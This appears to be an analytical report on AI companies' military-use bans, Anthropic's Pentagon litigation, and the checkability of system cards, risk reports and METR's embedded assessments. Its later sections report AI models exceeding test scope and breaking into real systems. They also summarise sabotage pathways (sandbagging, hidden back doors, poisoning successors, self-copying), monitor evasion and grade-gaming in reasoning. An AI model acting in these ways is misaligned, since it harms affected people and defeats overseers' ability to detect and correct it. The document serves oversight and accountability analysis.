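A use ban usually begins as a public principle, which describes only the company's own intentions and can be deleted at any time. To bind customers, the company has to put the ban in its usage policy, the rules that everyone accepts before using the product, or in a contract with a particular customer. It can enforce these rules technically by training the model to refuse certain requests or by running separate programs that screen them. It can also monitor what customers do and cut off those who break the rules.

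Technical limits often can't separate permitted uses from banned ones, because the purpose of a request is seldom clear from the request itself. Summarising a thousand intercepted messages is the same task whether foreign soldiers or American protesters wrote them, so a limit strict enough to protect the protesters will also obstruct legitimate intelligence work. Companies therefore loosen the limits for government customers and rely more on contracts to restrict use.

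Anthropic's litigation with the Pentagon produced an unusually exact description of how a use ban worked on a closed system. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a special version of Anthropic's model, through partner companies' platforms. The terms for those partners allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Claude Gov gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores, and the scoring program couldn't block anything. Anthropic also couldn't read the requests, or change or shut down a model after delivering it. The two bans existed only in the contract terms, and an official could have broken them without Anthropic finding out.

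A supplier that bans a use in its contract with a government has to trust the government to police itself, but the ban can still matter. Government lawyers read contracts, and an official whose superior asks for something the contract forbids has a reason to refuse and a document to show an inspector.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) set out a different arrangement. It promised that the models would run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's own classifiers and security-cleared staff involved, so that the company could check for itself whether the Pentagon kept to the limits. It criticised other developers for relying mainly on usage policies, and the court's description of Claude Gov suggests that this criticism was fair. But a classifier often can't tell where records came from or whether the people in them are American. A cleared engineer who noticed a breach might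 be unable to tell anyone outside, because the evidence would be secret.

### Google's weapons pledge

Google adopted its ban in response to employee protests. In 2017 the company began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in the spring of 2018, and about a dozen resigned. At the start of June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. A few days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, as well as weapons and other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. Pichai added that Google would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

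Google decided to end its part in Maven because of the protest, before it published the pledge. In October 2018, it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required certifications. The principles may have contributed to its withdrawal, but Google was unlikely to win the contract anyway.

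The wording also left a good deal of room, since a cloud service that an army uses for everything from payroll to planning doesn't have injury as its principal purpose. In 2021 Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government and its defence establishment. Google dismissed about 50 people after employees held sit-ins against the contract in April 2024.

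On 4 February 2025, Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that countries were competing to lead it. They wanted democracies to lead and companies to work with governments on national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but it doesn't name a product it will refuse to build. Competition between countries is a much stronger reason to help democratic governments defend themselves than to drop a ban on surveillance that violates international norms.

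Google has since become a significant supplier to the Pentagon. In July 2025, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. In December, Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for staff. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google had agreed to classified work for any lawful government purpose, shortly after hundreds of its employees had asked Pichai to refuse. Under the contract, according to the report, the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful operations.

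### OpenAI's two sets of limits

In January 2024 OpenAI removed the blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, Sam Biddle reported in The Intercept, but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. OpenAI said the new rules were clearer, and that it wanted to do some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with a Pentagon research agency. The change opened a large market to the company. By December 2024 it was working on defences against drones with Anduril, an arms maker, and in June 2025 it won a one-year Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) describes that contract as covering uses such as data analysis and cybersecurity.

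OpenAI reached its agreement for classified systems in late February 2026, hours after the government punished Anthropic for refusing to do similar work without limits. OpenAI announced three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a social credit system. The contract wording it published was narrower than these red lines, and OpenAI added to the wording within days.

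| | Wording of 28 February | After the additions of 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "all lawful purposes" | Unchanged |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information, read in line with existing law | Also no intentional domestic surveillance, including with personal data bought from companies |
| Intelligence agencies | Handling of private information must follow rules that require a foreign intelligence purpose | Agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement |
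| Autonomous weapons | The model may not independently direct them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Unchanged |

The first version limited surveillance mostly by listing laws that already applied. It would have done little about the analysis of bought personal data, the practice that worried Amodei, because much of that analysis is legal. The additions improve on this by naming bought data. They still cover only "deliberate" tracking, so an agency that collected Americans' data while pursuing a foreign target might argue that it had kept to the contract.

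The weapons clause is weaker than it looks. It cites a January 2023 Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which doesn't necessarily mean that a person must approve each strike. OpenAI relies more on cloud deployment, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That is plausible for a drone that has lost its radio link, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a connected drone.

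Pressure from staff and customers produced the additions. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* reports that OpenAI employees questioned the deal in public and that some users cancelled their accounts and moved to Claude, which reached the top of Apple's app chart. Townhall counted almost 500 OpenAI and Google employees who had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the first announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash*. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over the deal a few days later.

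Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that neither side had formally signed the new wording when it became public. OpenAI kept the full contract private. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army who leads the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told the SA Observer that outsiders therefore could not verify the company's claims. OpenAI claims, for example, that the contract holds the Pentagon to current laws and policies even if they change, but in the published extracts, only the weapons directive has a date that identifies its version.

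### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers from using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported that the Israeli military's Unit 8200 was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, for such surveillance. The unit had been storing recordings of millions of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, many of them in a data centre in the Netherlands.

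Three months earlier, Microsoft had announced that a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used the company's technology to target or harm people in Gaza. After the Guardian's report, it hired a law firm and began a second review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith credited the Guardian with information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself, because its privacy commitments prevented it from reading customers' data.

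This explanation is only partly convincing. Microsoft could not listen to the recordings, but it did not need them for its second review, which used the company's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages. These showed how much Dutch storage the ministry was using and which AI services it had bought. Microsoft had most of those records in May. The first review focused on targeting and harm, and a reviewer looking for evidence of air strikes could easily overlook a very large storage bill. The Guardian also reported that Satya Nadella, the chief executive, had met the unit's commander in 2021, though Microsoft said Nadella had not known what kind of data the unit planned to store. The newspaper said some executives worried that staff in Israel had not been fully open about what they knew.

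Microsoft's internal process for sensitive uses might have caught the project earlier, but it depends on product teams reporting their own work, and a sale of cloud storage may not have looked like an AI project. A supplier that respects its customers' privacy can still see who the customer is, how much it stores and which tools it buys. When a military intelligence unit orders a vast amount of storage for audio, along with AI services, the supplier has reason to ask about the intended use without waiting for press reports.

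Employees had been protesting for more than a year through the group No Azure for Apartheid, and that August some of them occupied Smith's office. Microsoft dismissed several of the protesters, then accepted part of their case a month later. The company didn't say how much revenue it gave up, and it kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. The Guardian reported that the unit moved its data out within days of the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon, so the surveillance probably continued without Microsoft.

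### Anthropic and the Pentagon

For almost two years, the Pentagon did not visibly object to Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and signed the July 2025 agreement with the bans in place. The dispute began that autumn, in talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans.

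Anthropic had different reasons for the two bans. Amodei rejected mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, even where the law allows it. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but thought today's models were too unreliable to control them. He offered to work with the Pentagon on improving their reliability. The weapons ban could therefore end as the technology improves, while the surveillance ban is meant to last at least until the law changes.

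On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the company's limits on use. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

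Under Secretary Emil Michael afterwards wrote a four-page justification, dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws.

| | Defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
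|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California (Judge Rita Lin) | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC (three judges) |
| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended the government's measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Next step | Government said it would appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

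The government argued that the military could not depend on a supplier it didn't trust. Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. After it became clear that Anthropic had no access to delivered models, the government argued instead that the company might hide something harmful in a future version. At a hearing in July, government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon couldn't inspect them like ordinary equipment, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). They also cited the company's conduct, pointing out that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation and that its leaders had discussed the dispute in the press during private negotiations.

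Anthropic replied that the government was punishing it for speaking out, and had done so without a warning or a chance to respond. In the district court, Lin found that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied the company due process, and misused a law about sabotage by adversaries. She noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and that officials had kept negotiating with a company they were treating as a potential saboteur and were discussing how to use Mythos. Anthropic lost only one of its main claims, that the president's order had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI elsewhere.

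The appeals court viewed much the same events differently and upheld the designation. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected the free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law to mean that a supplier that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its limits is not the sort of danger that justifies a blacklist.

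At the end of September, Lin's ruling still blocked one designation, but the other, narrower one remained in force. It bars Claude from the Pentagon's own sensitive systems, but the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend advised in April that companies could do other business with Anthropic and still work for the military. The case in Washington was continuing in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

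Anthropic lost its Pentagon business and a good deal of customer confidence because of the bans. More than 100 business customers contacted it, worried about the designation, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Lin's order of 26 March prevented most of that loss, and the company gained some ordinary users from OpenAI. The outcome was much better than Amodei could have counted on when he refused.

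### Whether companies should decide

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Many people who dislike his methods share the underlying concern. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a defence budget, but nobody elected Amodei. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of an essential system keeps control over lawful military uses.

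Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders offered in December 2025 to make exceptions to their bans if the Pentagon called them in real time to ask. No commander would want to call a software company during an attack. If Michael described the offer accurately, it was a mistake, because it replaced a fixed limit with the case-by-case approval that Anthropic says it never sought.

Anthropic's reply is that it was choosing what to sell and left operational decisions to the military. It described its two exceptions as "high-level usage areas" and had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. This is a good answer as long as other suppliers exist, and Hegseth told the company that he had many. If every capable developer refused the same use, they would together have something close to a veto. It would then matter a great deal whether they were protecting a right that Congress had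 neglected or blocking something the country needed.

The Pentagon's position is harder to defend on surveillance. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that is so, a contract that ruled out both would barely have restricted the military. Within days, the Pentagon also agreed with OpenAI on wording about bought data that went beyond what the law plainly requires, which weakens any argument that it was defending the principle that a supplier must not add limits to those in law. The agreement fits Lin's conclusion better than the government's, though it doesn't prove that the dispute was about Anthropic's attitude rather than its terms, since OpenAI's contract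 still permitted all lawful purposes.

Congress could settle the question of surveillance by limiting what agencies may do with data they buy. A supplier's refusal is a poor substitute for such a law because the government can fairly easily hire another company.

### What kept the bans in place

Who had to act to change or enforce a ban depended mostly on the contract. Google's pledge and OpenAI's original ban, like Axon's promise on face recognition, existed only in the companies' own published rules, so each company could drop its ban without asking anyone. Anthropic's bans were already in the terms for the Pentagon's use of Claude, so the Pentagon needed the company's consent to remove them, and Amodei could keep them by refusing to sign. Microsoft's terms allowed it to cut off the Israeli unit, but it could use that right only if it knew about the breach.

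Staff protests worked best when they coincided with other pressure on the company. Google's employees won in 2018, when the company feared losing scarce AI researchers and the contract was small. They lost in 2024 and 2026, when the contracts were larger and Google had shown that it would dismiss protesters. OpenAI's staff got results within days because customers were leaving at the same time. Microsoft's staff got results only after the Guardian published evidence that the company could check.

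Leadership best explains why Anthropic held out. It faced the same customer and the same demand as its rivals, and had more to lose because Claude was already widely used on classified systems. Two days before the refusal, it had dropped its pledge to pause development, so a general reluctance to change its promises can't be the reason. Its leaders seem to have judged that keeping the pause pledge would put them behind their competitors, while keeping the two bans would lose them only one customer. The second judgment was wrong, because the government also tried to take away many of their other customers.

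Competition weakened the bans because each customer could find another supplier. It also gave OpenAI a reason to strengthen its limits once users began moving to Claude. But ordinary users can penalize a company only for uses they hear about, and they will never hear about most of what an army does with a model on a classified network.

Anthropic's treatment has also made it riskier for other companies to refuse. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar punishment without any findings or process. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument, in its rehearing request, that the September ruling gives the secretary of war "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. That is a litigant's description, but a company deciding whether to write a new ban into a government contract now has to consider that it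 could lose far more than the contract.

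## Published reasons for release and what outsiders can check

Outsiders learn very little about what an army does with a model, but developers publish a good deal about the models themselves, mainly in system cards and risk reports. Readers can check some of the reasoning in these documents, but they have only the company's word for the rest.

### The system card for GPT-6 Astra

In its September 2026 card for Astra, OpenAI rates the model's abilities, describes the safeguards, reports tests of them and concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable.

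| Step | What OpenAI published | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Scores on known software flaws, and the results of expert-led attacks | Partly. The flaws are public, but OpenAI tested a version that rarely refuses |
| Safeguards against criminals | Refusal rates, and attempts by four hired firms to break the safeguards | Partly. Anyone can try to trick the released model |
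| Safeguards against the model itself | Decoy tests and a description of the monitors | No. The tests and monitors run inside OpenAI |
| Remaining risk | A conclusion and a summary of the reasons | Only whether it follows from the published evidence |

The card's account of Astra's abilities has the best outside support, because the security firm Irregular also ran its own tests. Outsiders can test the safeguards against criminals after launch. If someone finds a trick that reliably gets forbidden help from Astra, that will show the card overstated how well those safeguards work. Nobody outside can test the monitors this way.

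Critics can also use a company's card to challenge the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, for example, used figures from OpenAI's card to question Astra's perfect score on the decoy tests. A company that publishes awkward results gives readers a fair chance to disagree with it, even though it keeps the internal record of its decision private.

### Anthropic's risk report of August 2026

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* to try out the risk report format as practice for future obligations. They concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible.

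Anthropic published its much longer *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August. The public version has 186 pages, with some passages redacted, and covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. The assessment applies to the models Anthropic had on 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor called Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low", because its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests.

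The misalignment section is about a model that uses its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with them. Anthropic lists eight ways this could lead to catastrophe. For example, a model might hold back effort on safety research, hide a back door in code, poison the training data of its successors, or copy itself to computers outside the company. Anthropic then separates misalignment it knows about from misalignment it might have missed. The unknown kind could appear in almost everything the model does or only in particular contexts.

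For each kind, the argument in effect multiplies three quantities:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would do if nothing stopped it × chance that the safeguards fail

Anthropic expresses its estimates in words.

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Harm if nothing stopped it | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, staff have seen it | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate estimate | Somewhat low |
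| Unknown and limited to some contexts | Low expected harm, combining this step with the next | See previous column | Low |

Anthropic also claims that its eight pathways cover the danger well enough and that nobody is likely to have deliberately built a misaligned model. It supports the first claim mainly by saying that it thought hard and found no other important pathways. This is a weak basis for confidence, though it may be all anyone can say about unknown dangers.

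Most of the table depends on a separate claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, by which Anthropic means the ability to deliberately undermine its monitoring and testing. If staff look hard for severe misalignment and find none, that is important evidence only if this claim is right, because otherwise they would find nothing whether or not the models were severely misaligned. Anthropic acknowledges this in its list of limitations, where it also admits that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

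Anthropic's argument about safeguards is that a misaligned model would probably make many harmful attempts, many of them where monitors could detect them, and that staff would catch at least one and respond. If monitors caught one attempt in five, a model that made 20 attempts would have about a 1% chance (0.8^20) of escaping detection every time. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but if all 20 happen on a system the monitors don't cover, they will all be missed. Anthropic treats irreversible actions separately, because catching a second attempt is little use if the first has already done the damage.

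Readers can check whether these steps are consistent with each other and compare them with public incidents, but they can't test Model 2, which Anthropic kept for its own staff. The report has a long appendix on how the company monitors internal use, but readers have to trust Anthropic about the performance it describes. The company also included Claude's review of the assessment. A model may be good at finding gaps in an argument, but its review can't establish whether models like it are hiding something.

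Anthropic's August report lacked an analysis of one of the year's most relevant incidents. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that Mythos 5 had misbehaved while the institute was testing its cyber abilities. Anthropic published its rating ten days later, before it had reviewed the transcripts, and was open about the omission at the time. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which Anthropic published on 23 October, confirmed that the model had gone beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

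The company also reported its own lapses. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights several. In one, agents ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. In another, the models' written reasoning affected their grades in training, which can teach a model to write whatever earns a high grade. Outsiders could hardly have discovered either lapse, so a company that wanted only to reassure people would probably have left both out.

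### Late, missing and incomplete documents

Both documents are unusually detailed. Companies have sometimes published far less, or published it late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users within days, but did not publish a model card, its name for a system card, until mid-April. The first version was short and lacked much of the safety information experts wanted, and a fuller one followed at the end of April. Google said the model was still experimental, though the public could already use it. Sixty British lawmakers later accused the company of breaking a promise about openness it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

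OpenAI began selling GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 without publishing a system card for it. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get one because it was not a frontier model. This was a reasonable case, since OpenAI was about to release o3, a more capable model, with a card, but the company had decided for itself which models were important enough to need one. It published some safety scores for GPT-4.1 a month later, when it added the model to ChatGPT.

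xAI released Grok 4 without a card in July 2025 and published one in August, after researchers at rival companies had criticised it. Practice has improved since then at some companies. Google published a safety framework report for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the month it released the model, and OpenAI and Anthropic published long cards with Astra and Mythos Preview. Laws in California and Europe have also begun to require some of this. But even a card published on launch day explains a decision the company has already made.

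Results can be hard to interpret even when they are published on time. For example, Astra's score on OpenAI's bug-fixing test was published without a threshold for what would have counted as dangerous. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey in which staff judged how far Claude Opus 4.6 could automate their work. METR (2026), the nonprofit evaluator, reviewed that part of the report in May and found the sample too small and the questions too coarse and poorly framed. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Some statements contain almost no information, such as the o3 card's account of where the model's training data came from, which scored zero in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*.

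Models that stay inside a company are the largest gap in what outsiders can check. Companies normally publish a system card when they release a model, so a model that only employees use may not get one, although it can still do harm. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic's staff used Model 2 to write software and generate training data. Mistakes or sabotage in that work could affect later models. Anthropic told the public about Model 2 in August, which was better than waiting for a release, but outsiders learned of it only when the company chose to tell them. The same was true of the model OpenAI began training in late August.

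METR has tried to fill some of this gap. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models so it could study the danger of AI agents acting against their developers. The companies had to approve what METR disclosed, but METR wrote that they had removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from the exceptions it noted. The assessment covered only four weeks, however, and companies now train and replace models too quickly for occasional assessments to keep up.

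### METR's review of the misalignment argument

On 20 October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assesses the central argument of Anthropic's August report. METR worked from the company's internal version, which contained more of the evidence than the redacted public version. It reviewed only the misalignment section, which takes up more than 60 of the report's 186 pages.

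METR's best guess was that the risk was low in July, as Anthropic had said. METR's main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe in this way. It put much less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

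The risk may stay low as models improve if Anthropic's alignment training and monitoring are keeping it low, but it may rise with every improvement if it is low because the models aren't capable enough. By October the assessment was three months old, and Anthropic had released newer models. Someone who read only that METR agreed with the rating would have missed the more useful finding that the rating might not last.

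The unredacted text also included examples, withheld from the public by Anthropic, that led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Someone who reasoned correctly from the public report could therefore still have been too optimistic. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for withholding the examples, since describing what monitors miss could help someone evade them. But the omission also made the company look better, and nobody outside would have known that without METR.

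Jurkovic and colleagues also described METR's review as relatively lightweight, and they relied solely on Anthropic's report, without the wider access that METR gained later. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it did neither. METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions. The harsh verdict is good evidence that the veto did not soften this review much. The veto might have mattered more in a worse year for the company, if METR had found that the risk was high.

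In May, METR had similarly agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Other evidence persuaded METR, including its own tests and the absence of any reports that the model had automated a whole field. In both cases the company had probably reached the right answer without adequately supporting it, a problem that an internal reviewer who knows the expected answer can easily overlook.

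### How fast AI was speeding up research

The August report also covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The company treats a doubling of the earlier pace of progress as an early warning. It told the public that AI had made its work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with what METR had seen in the private version, where Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

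METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97-times speed-up. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was literally consistent with the central estimate, and Anthropic said publicly that it was less confident in this assessment. But readers could easily have thought the company was well short of its threshold, when the uncertainty was many times larger than the remaining gap. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold.

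METR also made its own estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free.

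METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of a common capability index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that this was uncertain. Outsiders can still learn a lot from the estimate because METR gave the range and the alternative result as well as the main figure.

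METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. METR published a table of which important evidence the evaluators could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

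### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside testers used to see much less than this. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given early versions of o3, and the versions it was considering for launch, to METR, other private testers and the American and British AI safety institutes. Such tests can show what a model does when someone gives it a task. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face's systems did so during development, and Apollo Research, another evaluator, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a final version could not have caught this. Apollo added that some risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. An assessor has to be inside the company to see those procedures.

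Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six received company equipment, workspace and access close to that of Anthropic's own staff. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors, each with its own agreed scope: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published its terms in the most detail, so they are the best comparison.

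| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, plus selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Scope | METR's risk assessments | OpenAI's alignment tests, for six weeks |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information |
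| Delay | METR published its first long assessment a week after its fieldwork ended | OpenAI sees the report first and can request a delay |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report, but can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

The lack of a veto improves on the terms of METR's October review, and it is the main point of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Redaction is a bigger concern. Anthropic described its right to redact as narrow, but it could remove any non-public information from the assessment METR published three weeks later, and it removed most of the best evidence. METR had started that work before the October announcement, so later projects may have stricter limits on redaction. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have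 less access and fewer rights to publish than METR.

OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the pilot and praised the choice of partners, but wrote that the pilot did not meet Altman's 12 September pledge.

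The ban on publishing results about internal models is the worst of OpenAI's terms. Transluce will examine at least one such model, and the public has no other independent way to learn about these models. But Transluce can give its full findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and can bring disputes to the committee if managers refuse access. A private warning to the committee may achieve more than a public report that omits the important findings. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed, and can say if redactions affected its conclusions.

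Apollo's project is longer, with six people at OpenAI for four months. They are looking for signs that models try to subvert their own safeguards, or those of later models, during training, testing and internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it is essential that Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its work. That right protects both readers and the assessor's reputation, because people might otherwise take the assessor's presence at the company as approval.

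Transluce's staff were due to begin only in early December, so the best evidence that embedding works comes from Anthropic, which found a mistake of its own while preparing for a visit from METR. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude might have attacked real systems during tests, and found three. In August, while collecting material to share with METR, it discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

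### The case for secrecy

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues for confidential review, saying it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some information would help criminals, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish their conclusions.

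The security part of this argument is strong. A full description of how Astra broke into a well-defended browser would show others how to do it, and a list of the monitors' blind spots would help both intruders and any future model trained on it. Readers are better off with a trustworthy summary of such evidence. The commercial part is harder to judge. Anthropic said it redacted METR's November assessment to avoid speeding up other developers, which might make everyone safer. But the redactions also protect the company's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

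Confidential review works better when the evidence has a fairly clear meaning than when experts could reasonably disagree about it. METR can confirm that a company ran a test, or that a private figure matches a public claim, and nobody else needs to see the data. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Other specialists might interpret it differently, but they can't see it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported.

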